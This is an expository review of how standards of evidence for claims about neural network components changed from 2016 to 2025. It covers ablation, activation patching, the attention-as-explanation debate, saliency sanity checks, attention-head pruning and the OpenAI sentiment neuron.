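# How standards of evidence for claims about the insides of neural networks changed, 2016 to 2025

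## Components, interventions and the kinds of claim made about them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program's outputs fit a body of examples. Because no one writes the rules that the weights carry out, engineers can run a trained network and measure its performance without knowing how it gets from input to output. Interpretability is the field of machine learning research that tries to find out how. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, aims to reverse engineer the computation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, likened this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

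Findings in this field are usually claims about a part of a network, such as that a neuron stores sentiment, a layer holds facts, or an attention head copies names. Researchers made many such claims between 2016 and 2025, and the evidence they required before accepting one changed over that period. These claims are hard to assess largely because "stores", "holds" and "copies" can each mean several things, and an experiment that supports one meaning may have no bearing on the others.

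### The parts of a transformer

Most of the disputed claims concern transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it, so at any depth the list equals the token's original numbers plus everything the earlier layers have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself, as Elhage and colleagues put it, and layers affect one another only by writing to it and reading from it. It has hundreds of numbers per token in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

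Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block consists of parallel attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Each head computes a weight for the current token and every earlier one, combines information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the current token's stream. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It computes many weighted sums of the stream's numbers and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. Each result scales its own fixed vector, and the block adds the scaled vectors to the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" only for these results.

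An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that any such part outputs while the network processes one input. Unlike weights, which stay fixed after training, activations change with the input. A direction is a weighted combination of activations treated as one quantity, such as 0.6 times one number minus 0.8 times another. Directions matter because the individual numbers in the residual stream are no more fundamental than other weighted combinations of them. If one rotated the whole stream and rotated every matrix that reads or writes it to match, the network would behave exactly the same. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, however, which gives researchers some reason to look for meaning in single neurons, though no guarantee of finding it.

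At the end the network multiplies the residual stream by one last matrix, the unembedding, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is the logit, and a standard formula (the softmax) converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because the stream is a sum and the last multiplication is linear, each logit is a sum as well. Leaving aside a rescaling step, and writing *u* for the unembedding's vector for a given token,

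logit = *u* · (input token) + Σ *u* · (output of each head) + Σ *u* · (output of each feed-forward block).

A researcher can thus read off how much each head adds directly to the logit for "Rome", or to the difference between the logits for "Rome" and "Paris". Probabilities are a poorer measure because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But the sum shows only direct contributions. A head may also affect the result through later layers that use its output, and researchers have to intervene in the computation to trace that influence.

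Below, "component" means anything a claim is about, whether a neuron, an attention head, a layer, a direction or a feature extracted by another trained model.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablating a component means removing its contribution while the network processes an input and observing the effect on the output. The idea comes from neuroscience. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) applied it to image classifiers and found that some of the networks' representations were redundant.

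Later layers still take the ablated component's output as input, so the experimenter has to choose a replacement value. The usual choices are zero, the component's average over many inputs, or its value on some other input. Any of these can distort the result. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero in its main experiments and repeats them with averages, because zero is not inherently a neutral value for a component. Averages can also be values that the network never produces. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) cites the example of two neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle. Their average is the circle's centre, which the pair never produces. If performance collapses after an ablation, the cause may therefore be the unusual replacement value rather than the loss of the component.

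Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a network into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but replaces one component's activation with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the sentence names. The choice of prompts determines which components patching can find. Patching from the Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead locate components that carry information about the language of the text. A component whose activation is the same on both prompts will not show up, however much the answer depends on it.

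Patching can go in either direction between a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks, while denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns. Heimersheim and Nanda treat noising as a test of necessity and denoising as a test of sufficiency, and they stress that the two are not symmetric.

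### Five meanings of "this component does X"

The weakest reading is a correlation in which the component's activity goes up when X is present. Recordings from ordinary runs are enough to support it if they include plenty of inputs without X. A neuron that is active on French text, for example, may turn out to be active on everything that is not English.

Decodability is the claim that a probe, a small classifier trained separately, can predict X from the network's activations. The probe may combine thousands of activations, so no single one need track X. The evidence is the probe's accuracy on examples it has not seen, compared with a baseline because a flexible probe can learn a task largely by itself. Accuracy also depends on the type of probe. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out a case in which a network packs two rarely active features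 into one number. A linear readout never accounts for more than half the variance of either feature, while a simple nonlinear one recovers both almost perfectly as the features get rarer. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that X is absent. High accuracy also does not establish that the network uses X. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a parallel in human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

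A component is necessary for X if X fails without it, which ablation and noising can test. The result holds for the replacement value and prompts that the experimenter used, and it means little unless other behaviours survive the same treatment, because a network that can no longer produce grammatical text will also fail at X. Hu and colleagues draw a warning from zebra finches, in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, whereas the bird recovers from the deficit caused by a permanent lesion there. Sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits downstream, so its effect does not cleanly measure the region's own contribution.

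Sufficiency means that the component can produce X when the rest of the network is removed or corrupted. Two different experiments are described as tests of sufficiency. One is denoising, and the other ablates everything except the proposed components and checks whether the behaviour survives. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) did the second with a model of proteins. In a toy case from Heimersheim and Nanda, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its saved activation already contains the result of the head's work. If the head is ablated and the neuron is kept, the answer is lost. A successful denoising result therefore identifies a point through which the needed information passes, which may be much less than the full set of components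 that produce the behaviour.

The strongest reading is that the component computes X by a stated mechanism. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, derive this reading from the idea of a causal mechanism, a function that turns causes into effects. To support such a claim, a researcher has to name the operation and derive predictions from it. Hu and colleagues ask for predictions of where and when an intervention should have an effect, which later quantities should change and how, and which should stay the same. The top level of Shi and colleagues' six-level scale similarly requires the account to predict the results of interventions it was not fitted to.

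### When necessity and sufficiency disagree

Suppose a small network outputs max(a, b), the larger of two numbers, where component A supplies a and component B supplies b. On the input considered here, both supply 1. Removing a component means setting its number to 0, and restoring one means setting its number back to 1 after both have been removed. The table shows the output under this rule and two others.

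| Rule | Both supply 1 | One removed | Both removed | One restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| min(a, b) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a + b | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When a network outputs the maximum of two equal components, A and B, ablating either one alone changes nothing, so neither is necessary. Restoring either one alone brings back the full output, so each is sufficient. Both results are correct, but an experimenter who ran only the ablations would discard the two components that together account for the entire output. If the network outputs the minimum instead, each component is necessary and neither is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with logic gates, where denoising finds both inputs of an OR gate in one pass and noising finds both inputs of an AND gate.

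Philosophers call the max case overdetermination. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Mueller uses this example to argue that ablating one component at a time systematically misses redundant causes. How often this happens in practice is less clear. When several components push towards the same output, their effects more often add up, as in the bottom row of the table, and ablating any one of them then changes the output measurably. In July 2024 Mueller knew of no confirmed case of strict overdetermination in a large language model. There were confirmed cases of a related phenomenon, preemption, in which a second component takes over only after the first is removed. Single ablations then detect the first component but miss the second.

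The mismatch does not depend on a contrived rule. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealised network, that the success of a patch and the damage from an ablation depend on different quantities, and that neither bounds the other without further assumptions. Ablating components in every combination would be a remedy, but it quickly becomes impractical, since 20 components already have more than a million subsets. Mueller instead recommends both ablating a component where it is active and injecting a high activation where it is not.

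Even a complete set of removals and restorations would not determine the mechanism. The rules max(a, b), a + b − ab and min(1, a + b) give the same output in every column of the table, but they can differ on inputs the table does not contain. If both components supply 0.5, for example, the outputs are 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Two networks can even give the same output on every possible input and still work differently inside, which is why *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) treats behaviour as weak evidence about how a network computes.

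### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). Association concerns what one can learn by observing, for instance that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Intervention concerns what happens when someone changes something, such as a price. Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened if something in a past case had been different. Information from one level cannot answer questions at a higher one. For example, old sales records alone cannot show how customers would react to a new price.

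Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the levels to refusal, the behaviour in which a language model declines a harmful request. If activations at some layer predict whether the model refuses, refusal is decodable there, but this does not show whether that layer produces it. If overwriting those activations makes the model refuse more or less often, then intervening at that layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. This does not show that those activations are the refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold up against new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusal). The counterfactual question is which change in the activations would have made the model refuse on a particular run where a jailbreak succeeded, and the answer applies only to that run.

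The five meanings fall on the levels as follows.

| Claim about a component | Evidence | Level |
|---|---|---|
| It is more active when the model refuses | Recordings over refused and answered prompts | Association |
| A probe can predict refusal from it | Accuracy on unseen prompts, against a baseline | Association |
| Refusals stop without it | Ablation or noising | Intervention; counterfactual for one given prompt |
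| It can produce refusals when the rest is removed or corrupted | Denoising, or ablating everything else | Intervention; counterfactual for one given prompt |
| It computes refusal by a stated procedure | Successful predictions about intermediate values and new interventions | Intervention and counterfactual |

Claims that a component is necessary are contested. Joshi and colleagues, who also propose rules for wording claims, treat necessity as counterfactual and hold that it requires a model of what stays fixed when the component changes, which ordinary patching experiments do not supply. Yet Mueller, a co-author of that paper, had written two years earlier that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in neural networks, since the experimenter controls every value in the computation. Both seem right about different things. Rerunning the same prompt with one activation changed shows what the altered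 network outputs on that prompt. But the experimenter must still decide whether "without this component" means replacing its activation with zero, an average or a value from another prompt, and whether later components may compensate.

Evidence at the right level can still fit several explanations equally well. Joshi and colleagues use the term identifiability for the further requirement that the evidence rule out the alternatives. Each rule that matched max(a, b) in the table above is such an alternative.

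### The methods in order of appearance

The dates come from the history by Saphra and Wiegreffe, the references in Heimersheim and Nanda and, for ablation, Meyes and colleagues. Each date marks an early use on neural networks, though several of the ideas are older.

- 2014: saliency maps, which rank parts of an input by how strongly the output responds to small changes in them
- 2015: attention maps, which display the weights that a network's attention mechanism gives to each word
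- 2016: probes for grammatical and other linguistic properties
- 2017: the search for single neurons in language models that track a named property
- 2019: ablation studies modelled on neuroscience
- 2020: activation patching in language models, and circuits (sets of connected components) in image networks
- 2021: circuit analysis of small transformers
- 2022: path patching, which alters one connection at a time, and causal scrubbing, which tests a whole proposed circuit
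- 2023: sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a language model's activations as sums of a few learned features

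## Attention weights and saliency maps as explanations

Around 2016, researchers often explained a text classifier's decision by colouring each input word according to its attention weight. Most of these classifiers were recurrent networks, which read text word by word, and they usually had a single attention mechanism, whereas a transformer has many attention heads.

Take a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Its encoder, a bidirectional LSTM, reads the review once forwards and once backwards and produces a list of numbers *h*ₜ, called a hidden state, for each position *t*. The attention mechanism scores every hidden state, converts the scores into weights and averages the hidden states with those weights:

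score: *s*ₜ = *v* · tanh(*W h*ₜ + *b*)

weight: αₜ = exp(*s*ₜ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

summary: *c* = Σₜ αₜ *h*ₜ

prediction: *p* = σ(*θ* · *c*)

Training determines *v*, *W*, *b* and *θ* together with the LSTM's weights, and σ turns the final number into a probability. The attention weights are positive and sum to 1, so researchers can display them over the words as a heat map without further processing.

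Such maps had looked convincing in translation. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) plotted which English words their network attended to as it wrote each French word. When it translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the network matched "zone" with "Area" first, then went back to the two adjectives. When it translated "the" in "the man", it attended to both words, which is correct because the French article depends on the noun. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) wrote in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models", although their own method was to erase words and measure how the output changed.

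The evidence for reading the maps as explanations was that they looked right. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) reviews studies that found attention matches word alignment imperfectly even in translation. Classification has no alignment to compare the map with, so a reader can only judge whether the highlighted words seem like good reasons for the label.

### Saliency maps of networks with random weights

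Researchers working on images likewise judged saliency maps by eye. The simplest saliency map shows the gradient, which measures how strongly the score for a class responds to a small change in each pixel. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked what saliency methods would produce for a network that had learned nothing.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random ones in 17 stages, from the output layer down, and recomputed the saliency maps at each stage. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change substantially. Plain gradient maps did change, as did those from GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer. But Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, produced almost the same map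 of a bird image for the randomised network as for the trained one. Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM, also failed the test.

With two other popular methods, integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input, the outline of the bird remained visible after several stages, but the rank correlation between the signed values of the old and new maps dropped to about zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the input, so the image shows through even when the gradient is noise, and someone comparing the maps by eye would have missed the change.

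In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained smaller networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet their Guided Backpropagation maps still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces very similar pictures. The maps highlight edges partly because of the network's architecture. When a small filter slides over a uniform patch, the same units switch on everywhere and the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, and so does the gradient. Edges therefore appear even if the filter's weights are random.

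This test gave researchers a baseline for judging saliency maps, and they later ran similar controls on sparse dictionaries. A map that passes can still be wrong about what the network used. Failing is also weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label and gave a visibly different map for a random network, so it passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) agreed that methods which leave the gradients unmodified respond to randomised weights, but cautioned that results depend on the randomisation method.

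### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether the words with high attention weights are responsible for a classifier's output. They knew of no earlier formal test of this. They trained classifiers on film reviews, tweets, news and hospital discharge notes, and also tested question answering and inference between pairs of sentences. If attention explains a prediction, they reasoned, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

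In its first test, "Attention is not Explanation" ranked the words of each text by attention and again by gradient, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was about 0.37 on IMDB film reviews. Leaving ties aside, the two rankings put just over two thirds of all word pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance. When words were instead ranked by how much the output changed when each was left out, the average correlation with attention was about 0.30. For classifying posts as hockey or baseball, the correlation between attention and gradients was only about 0.1.

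Jain and Wallace then replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, leaving the attention mechanism to average the results. On IMDB, the correlation between attention weights and gradients rose to about 0.65. This suggests that the LSTM's mixing of words causes much of the disagreement. Its hidden state at the word "waste" also carries information from the rest of the review, so a high weight there is not a weight on "waste" alone. The comparison also answers part of an objection they raise themselves, that the many irrelevant words in a text add noise to τ. Such noise should also have lowered the correlations for the simple encoder and those between gradients and leaving words out, but both were considerably higher.

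The second test changed a trained network's attention weights while keeping everything else fixed. Shuffling them at random 100 times per text often made little difference to the prediction, even where one word had most of the weight. For each text, Jain and Wallace then searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 with either. Such alternatives existed for a large share of texts. The main exception was the detection of diabetes in hospital notes, where a few words are enough to identify a positive case and moving attention away from them changed the output.

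The formula for the prediction shows why alternatives are easy to find. Since *c* is a weighted average,

*θ* · *c* = Σₜ αₜ (*θ* · *h*ₜ),

so the output depends only on the weighted average of one number per word. Suppose three words have the numbers −5, −4 and −3. Putting all the weight on the second word gives −4, and so does splitting it equally between the first and the third, although the two heat maps have no word in common. If the LSTM has spread the evidence so evenly that every word has nearly the same number, any weights at all will do. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, cite later work that did find the hidden states of such networks to be highly similar.

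### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results and disputed the second test. They argued that a network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so replacing the weights one text at a time does not show that any trained network would produce the replacements. They also argued that finding a second explanation does not make the first false. An average IMDB review has 179 words and the output is a single number, so many different weightings are bound to produce the same output.

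"Attention is not not Explanation" (2019) proposed four tests. The simplest was to train the same network with its attention fixed at equal weights for every word. On two news tasks, this lowered F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, by less than 0.01. The paper dropped both tasks, reasoning that attention a model does not need cannot explain its decisions. On IMDB, F1 fell from 0.902 to 0.879, so learned attention helped, but too little to expect that shuffling the weights would lower F1 dramatically.

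Next they trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting weights, to see how much attention varies from that alone. It hardly varied on short film-review sentences (SST, in the table below) but varied a great deal for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less remarkable.

The third test used a diagnostic model, a small network that processes each word separately and combines the results using weights supplied from outside. If an LSTM's attention weights are arbitrary, they should not help another model. The table gives the F1 scores from the first and third tests.

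| Network and attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Diagnostic model, equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Diagnostic model, learned by itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Diagnostic model, taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Diagnostic model, taken from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

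The diagnostic model did better on all four tasks with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights contain information about which words matter for the task. But this is close to a decodability result, and it doesn't show whether the LSTM's prediction for a particular review depended on the words with high weights.

The adversary in the last row comes from Wiegreffe and Pinter's fourth test, which addressed their own first objection. They trained a complete network to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible from the original's. On IMDB, the average difference was 0.615, out of a maximum of about 0.69, and F1 was 0.905, so a trained network can make the same decisions with very different attention. On diabetes, F1 fell to 0.690 at a similar difference. The adversary's weights were also poor guides for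 the diagnostic model, except on anaemia, where they differed less from the original's.

Both papers reached more qualified conclusions than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that adversarial attention exists for some tasks, which should concern anyone who wants one true, faithful explanation from an attention map, but that the text-by-text search had considerably exaggerated how easily attention can be manipulated. Jain and Wallace granted that gradients are no ground truth for importance, and that attention and gradients might still give similar rankings for the few top words. They also granted that their alternative weights might be unlikely under the attention mechanism itself, and that a prediction may have several plausible explanations. They had tested only a handful of attention designs and had not tested translation. The omission of translation matters because,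 according to research that Bastings and Filippova cite, equal attention weights badly damage a translation model. Attention may simply contribute little to text classification.

### Removing words in order of attention

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding standard. They asked only whether attention ranks the hidden states it receives by importance, regardless of how those states relate to the original words. To test this, they set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1, because otherwise the summary vector would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred during training.

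Removing the item with the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in 84 to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the class predicted by the paper's main model. A further test therefore removed items one after another, in order of attention, until the class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. The attention order needed fewer than a random order in many cases, but often more than an order based on gradients. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order changed the class first in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did.

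The encoder mattered here as well. Models whose encoders mixed each word with only its two neighbours on each side changed their decision after far fewer removals than models with a recurrent encoder. With no encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This supports the explanation that Jain and Wallace had guessed at. The most useful lasting result of the debate over recurrent classifiers is that an attention map reveals more about the words when the network has mixed them less before attention acts.

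### Plausible and faithful explanations

Some of the disagreement was over the meaning of "explanation". *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argued for separating two qualities that earlier work had named but often conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. In that setting, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

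Human ratings therefore cannot measure faithfulness, and neither can how well people perform when they use the explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg show the second point with an imaginary system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and make better decisions, even though the maps had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

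They also traced the tests of faithfulness back to three assumptions: that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, that a model treats similar inputs alike only if its reasoning about them is similar, and that each part of the input contributes independently. On their reading, Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights relies on the second assumption, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply relies mainly on the first. The first assumption is hard to accept as it stands, since networks with identical behaviour can work differently inside. A trained adversary therefore shows that predictions do not determine attention, which is weaker than showing that the original network's attention misrepresents that network.

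Jacovi and Goldberg expected any explanation simpler than the model to fail somewhere, so a search for counterexamples would always succeed. They asked instead for degrees of faithfulness, measured for particular tasks or kinds of input. Bastings and Filippova argued that a developer who wants to know which words mattered should use saliency methods, because these follow the whole computation from input to output, while attention weights describe one step of it. The advice is sound, but saliency methods need checks too. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that some are unreliable, and that deleting a word can change the output merely because the damaged text is unlike anything in the training data.

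### Removing whole heads

Transformers have dozens of attention heads, each with its own attention map, and researchers began to ask what each head contributes. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied the 48 heads in a translation model's encoder, the half that reads the source sentence. They first labelled heads by where each one attended. Some pointed at a neighbouring word at least 90% of the time, some followed a grammatical relation, and one in the first layer pointed at the rarest words.

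The grammatical labels required a baseline because a verb's object, for example, tends to sit at a typical distance from the verb. In an English–Russian model, the best head found the object in 78% of cases, compared with 41% for always guessing the most common position. For adjectives that modify nouns, the figures were 74% and 72%, so a head that seems to find adjectives may do little more than attend to the word immediately to the left.

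To test whether these heads mattered, Voita and colleagues gave each head a gate that could shut it off, added a penalty for open gates and continued training. They removed 38 of the 48 heads, and the network lost only 0.15 BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for similarity to human translations. Heads with recognisable roles were removed last, and every role was still present when 17 heads were left. This is better evidence than a map, but the encoder kept learning during the pruning. When few heads remained, some that had tracked position began to track grammar as well. The result therefore shows how many heads the network can do without after it adapts, which may be more than it could lose without further training.

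Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed attention heads from trained models without retraining them. In a large translation model, only 8 of the 96 encoder heads made a significant difference when removed one at a time, and removing 4 of those 8 improved the translations. When heads were removed cumulatively, starting with the least important, the model could lose only about 20% of all its heads before performance fell sharply. For BERT, a transformer they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the limit was about 40%. The single removals therefore did not show that nearly all heads were idle, because heads can compensate for one another. The translation model also needed more than one head in its last layer of attention from the decoder to the source sentence, where keeping only the best head lowered the score by 13.5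 BLEU.

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) offers one theoretical explanation for the surplus heads. In its simplified model, a network with *H* heads, trained on data with *F* hidden features, can do without about *H* − *F* of its heads, which leaves roughly one per feature. The paper also points out that attention maps can mislead because a head's weights must sum to 1. A head with nothing relevant to attend to still has to place its weight somewhere, so the map shows attention that serves no purpose.

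### Attention maps in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still draw attention maps but give them a smaller role. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recommend using them to suggest hypotheses to test by intervening on heads, which is also how researchers came to study induction heads. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, accept that attention weights do not directly determine a model's output. They multiply the weights by gradients, use the result as part of a method for dividing credit among the words, and compare that method with others on three quantitative measures. Researchers also now routinely check saliency maps by randomising the model's weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies Adebayo and colleagues' version of this test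 to a new image model and reports that its maps change substantially, as they should.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, also tested the old assumption directly in language models that generate text. They studied articles, prepositions and punctuation, which some researchers think help a model hold on to context. Inserting commas at clause boundaries improved predictions 40 to 80 tokens later. If the commas help because the model attends to them, making it attend more to such tokens should help further. Dangal and Shakya added a constant to these tokens' attention scores in every head, before the step that turns scores into weights, which raised the attention the tokens received by 16 to 24%. Predictions from GPT-2 and a small LLaMA model did not improve, a larger LLaMA model showed signs of harm,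 and gains and losses in a fourth model roughly cancelled out.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens contribute through what the model computes at their positions, and that average attention describes the computation but does not control it. The experiment is small, with models of at most 3.2 billion parameters and two random seeds for each LLaMA result. They also confirmed the extra attention only at a distance of 5 tokens, but measured its effect on predictions at 40 to 90. The question still matters in practice because memory-saving methods such as H2O and SnapKV use attention scores to select which parts of a long text a model may discard.

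## The sentiment neuron

In 2017, two years before the dispute over attention weights, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI reported in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* that one unit in a language model tracked whether a review was favourable. They were testing whether a model trained only to predict text would pick up information useful for classifying it, and were not looking for such a unit. They trained a recurrent network with a single layer of 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network read one byte (usually one character) at a time and predicted the next, without labels showing which reviews were positive.

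To turn the network into a classifier, Radford and colleagues ran it over each labelled text, took the final values of all 4,096 units and fitted a logistic regression to them with an L1 penalty, which pushes the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the regression used surprisingly few units, which led the team to one that was highly predictive by itself.

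After the network read IMDB film reviews, this unit's final values formed two clearly separated peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A threshold on the unit alone classified 92.30% of test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues inferred from this small difference that almost all the sentiment information the model retains is "represented in the very compact form of a single scalar". In its announcement, OpenAI wrote without qualification that the unit "contains almost all of the sentiment signal".

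Radford and colleagues also intervened on the unit by fixing its value while the model generated text. With the unit held at 1, the model produced reviews such as one beginning "Best hammock ever!", and with it held at −1, complaints such as "A waste of time and money." This is better evidence that the unit affects the model's output than any classification score, but the paper prints only ten samples, gives no success rate and does not show the effect of fixing another unit. Several of the negative samples also contain praise, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

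The team replicated the result in a second, nearly identical network, which they trained for a later version of *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* submitted to a 2018 conference. The best single unit in that network scored 92.42% on IMDB.

The two accuracies are weaker evidence than they seem that the network represents sentiment in a single scalar. They show that adding the other 4,095 units to the sentiment neuron improves classification little, but the same would be true if those units duplicated the neuron's information. Telling these cases apart requires removing the neuron and classifying with the remaining units.

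### Classifying without the neuron

Donnelly and Roegiest did this with OpenAI's released weights in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019). They trained classifiers on all the units, on all but the sentiment neuron, and on the sentiment neuron alone. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in percent on two sets of short film reviews (SST and MR), customer reviews (CR), and IMDB.

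| Units given to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points, and accuracy on SST rose slightly. On every dataset, the other units together were more accurate than the neuron alone. Donnelly and Roegiest then trained a classifier on 100 randomly chosen units and repeated this 1,000 times with new draws. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment neuron on SST, although only about one draw in 41 would include it.

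These results refute the claim that the network stores sentiment in one unit and almost nowhere else. The neuron is still remarkable, since matching it takes about a hundred ordinary units. The results also do not count against its influence on generation, because Donnelly and Roegiest did not test the text the model generates.

They removed the sentiment neuron from the classifier's inputs after the language model had read the text with every unit in place, so they did not ablate anything in the model itself. In a recurrent network, the units' values at each step feed into the computation of the next, so the sentiment neuron had already influenced the other 4,095 units by the time the classifier received their values. Those units may have tracked sentiment independently, or they may have received it from the neuron. Fixing the neuron at a neutral value while the model reads, and only then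 training a classifier on the other units, would help distinguish these possibilities.

*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) ablated units in recurrent language models and measured the effect on grammatical agreement. In Italian models, removing 3 of the 1,300 units brought performance close to chance on sentences where the nouns called for conflicting forms. A similar test of the sentiment neuron would silence it while the model generates reviews and count how many of them still keep a consistent tone.

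Donnelly and Roegiest also found that the classifier depended heavily on how a text ends. With all units available, adding the word "Wonderful" to every SST test sentence cut accuracy from 91.76% to 52.17%. On the much longer IMDB reviews, it took ten added words to cause a similar drop. When the classifier received each unit's average over the whole text instead of its final value, one added word made almost no difference on SST. Radford and colleagues had described the neuron as a running estimate of local sentiment and suspected that the model focused on the last few sentences. A high score on complete reviews therefore does not show that the neuron represents the sentiment of the whole review.

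### Selective units and important units

Researchers working on image classifiers were meanwhile asking whether units with a recognisable preference matter more than others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, listed the sentiment neuron among the selective units that had attracted attention, and objected that nobody had tested whether selectivity predicts importance. They measured it for each unit as

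selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activity on the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one scores 1.

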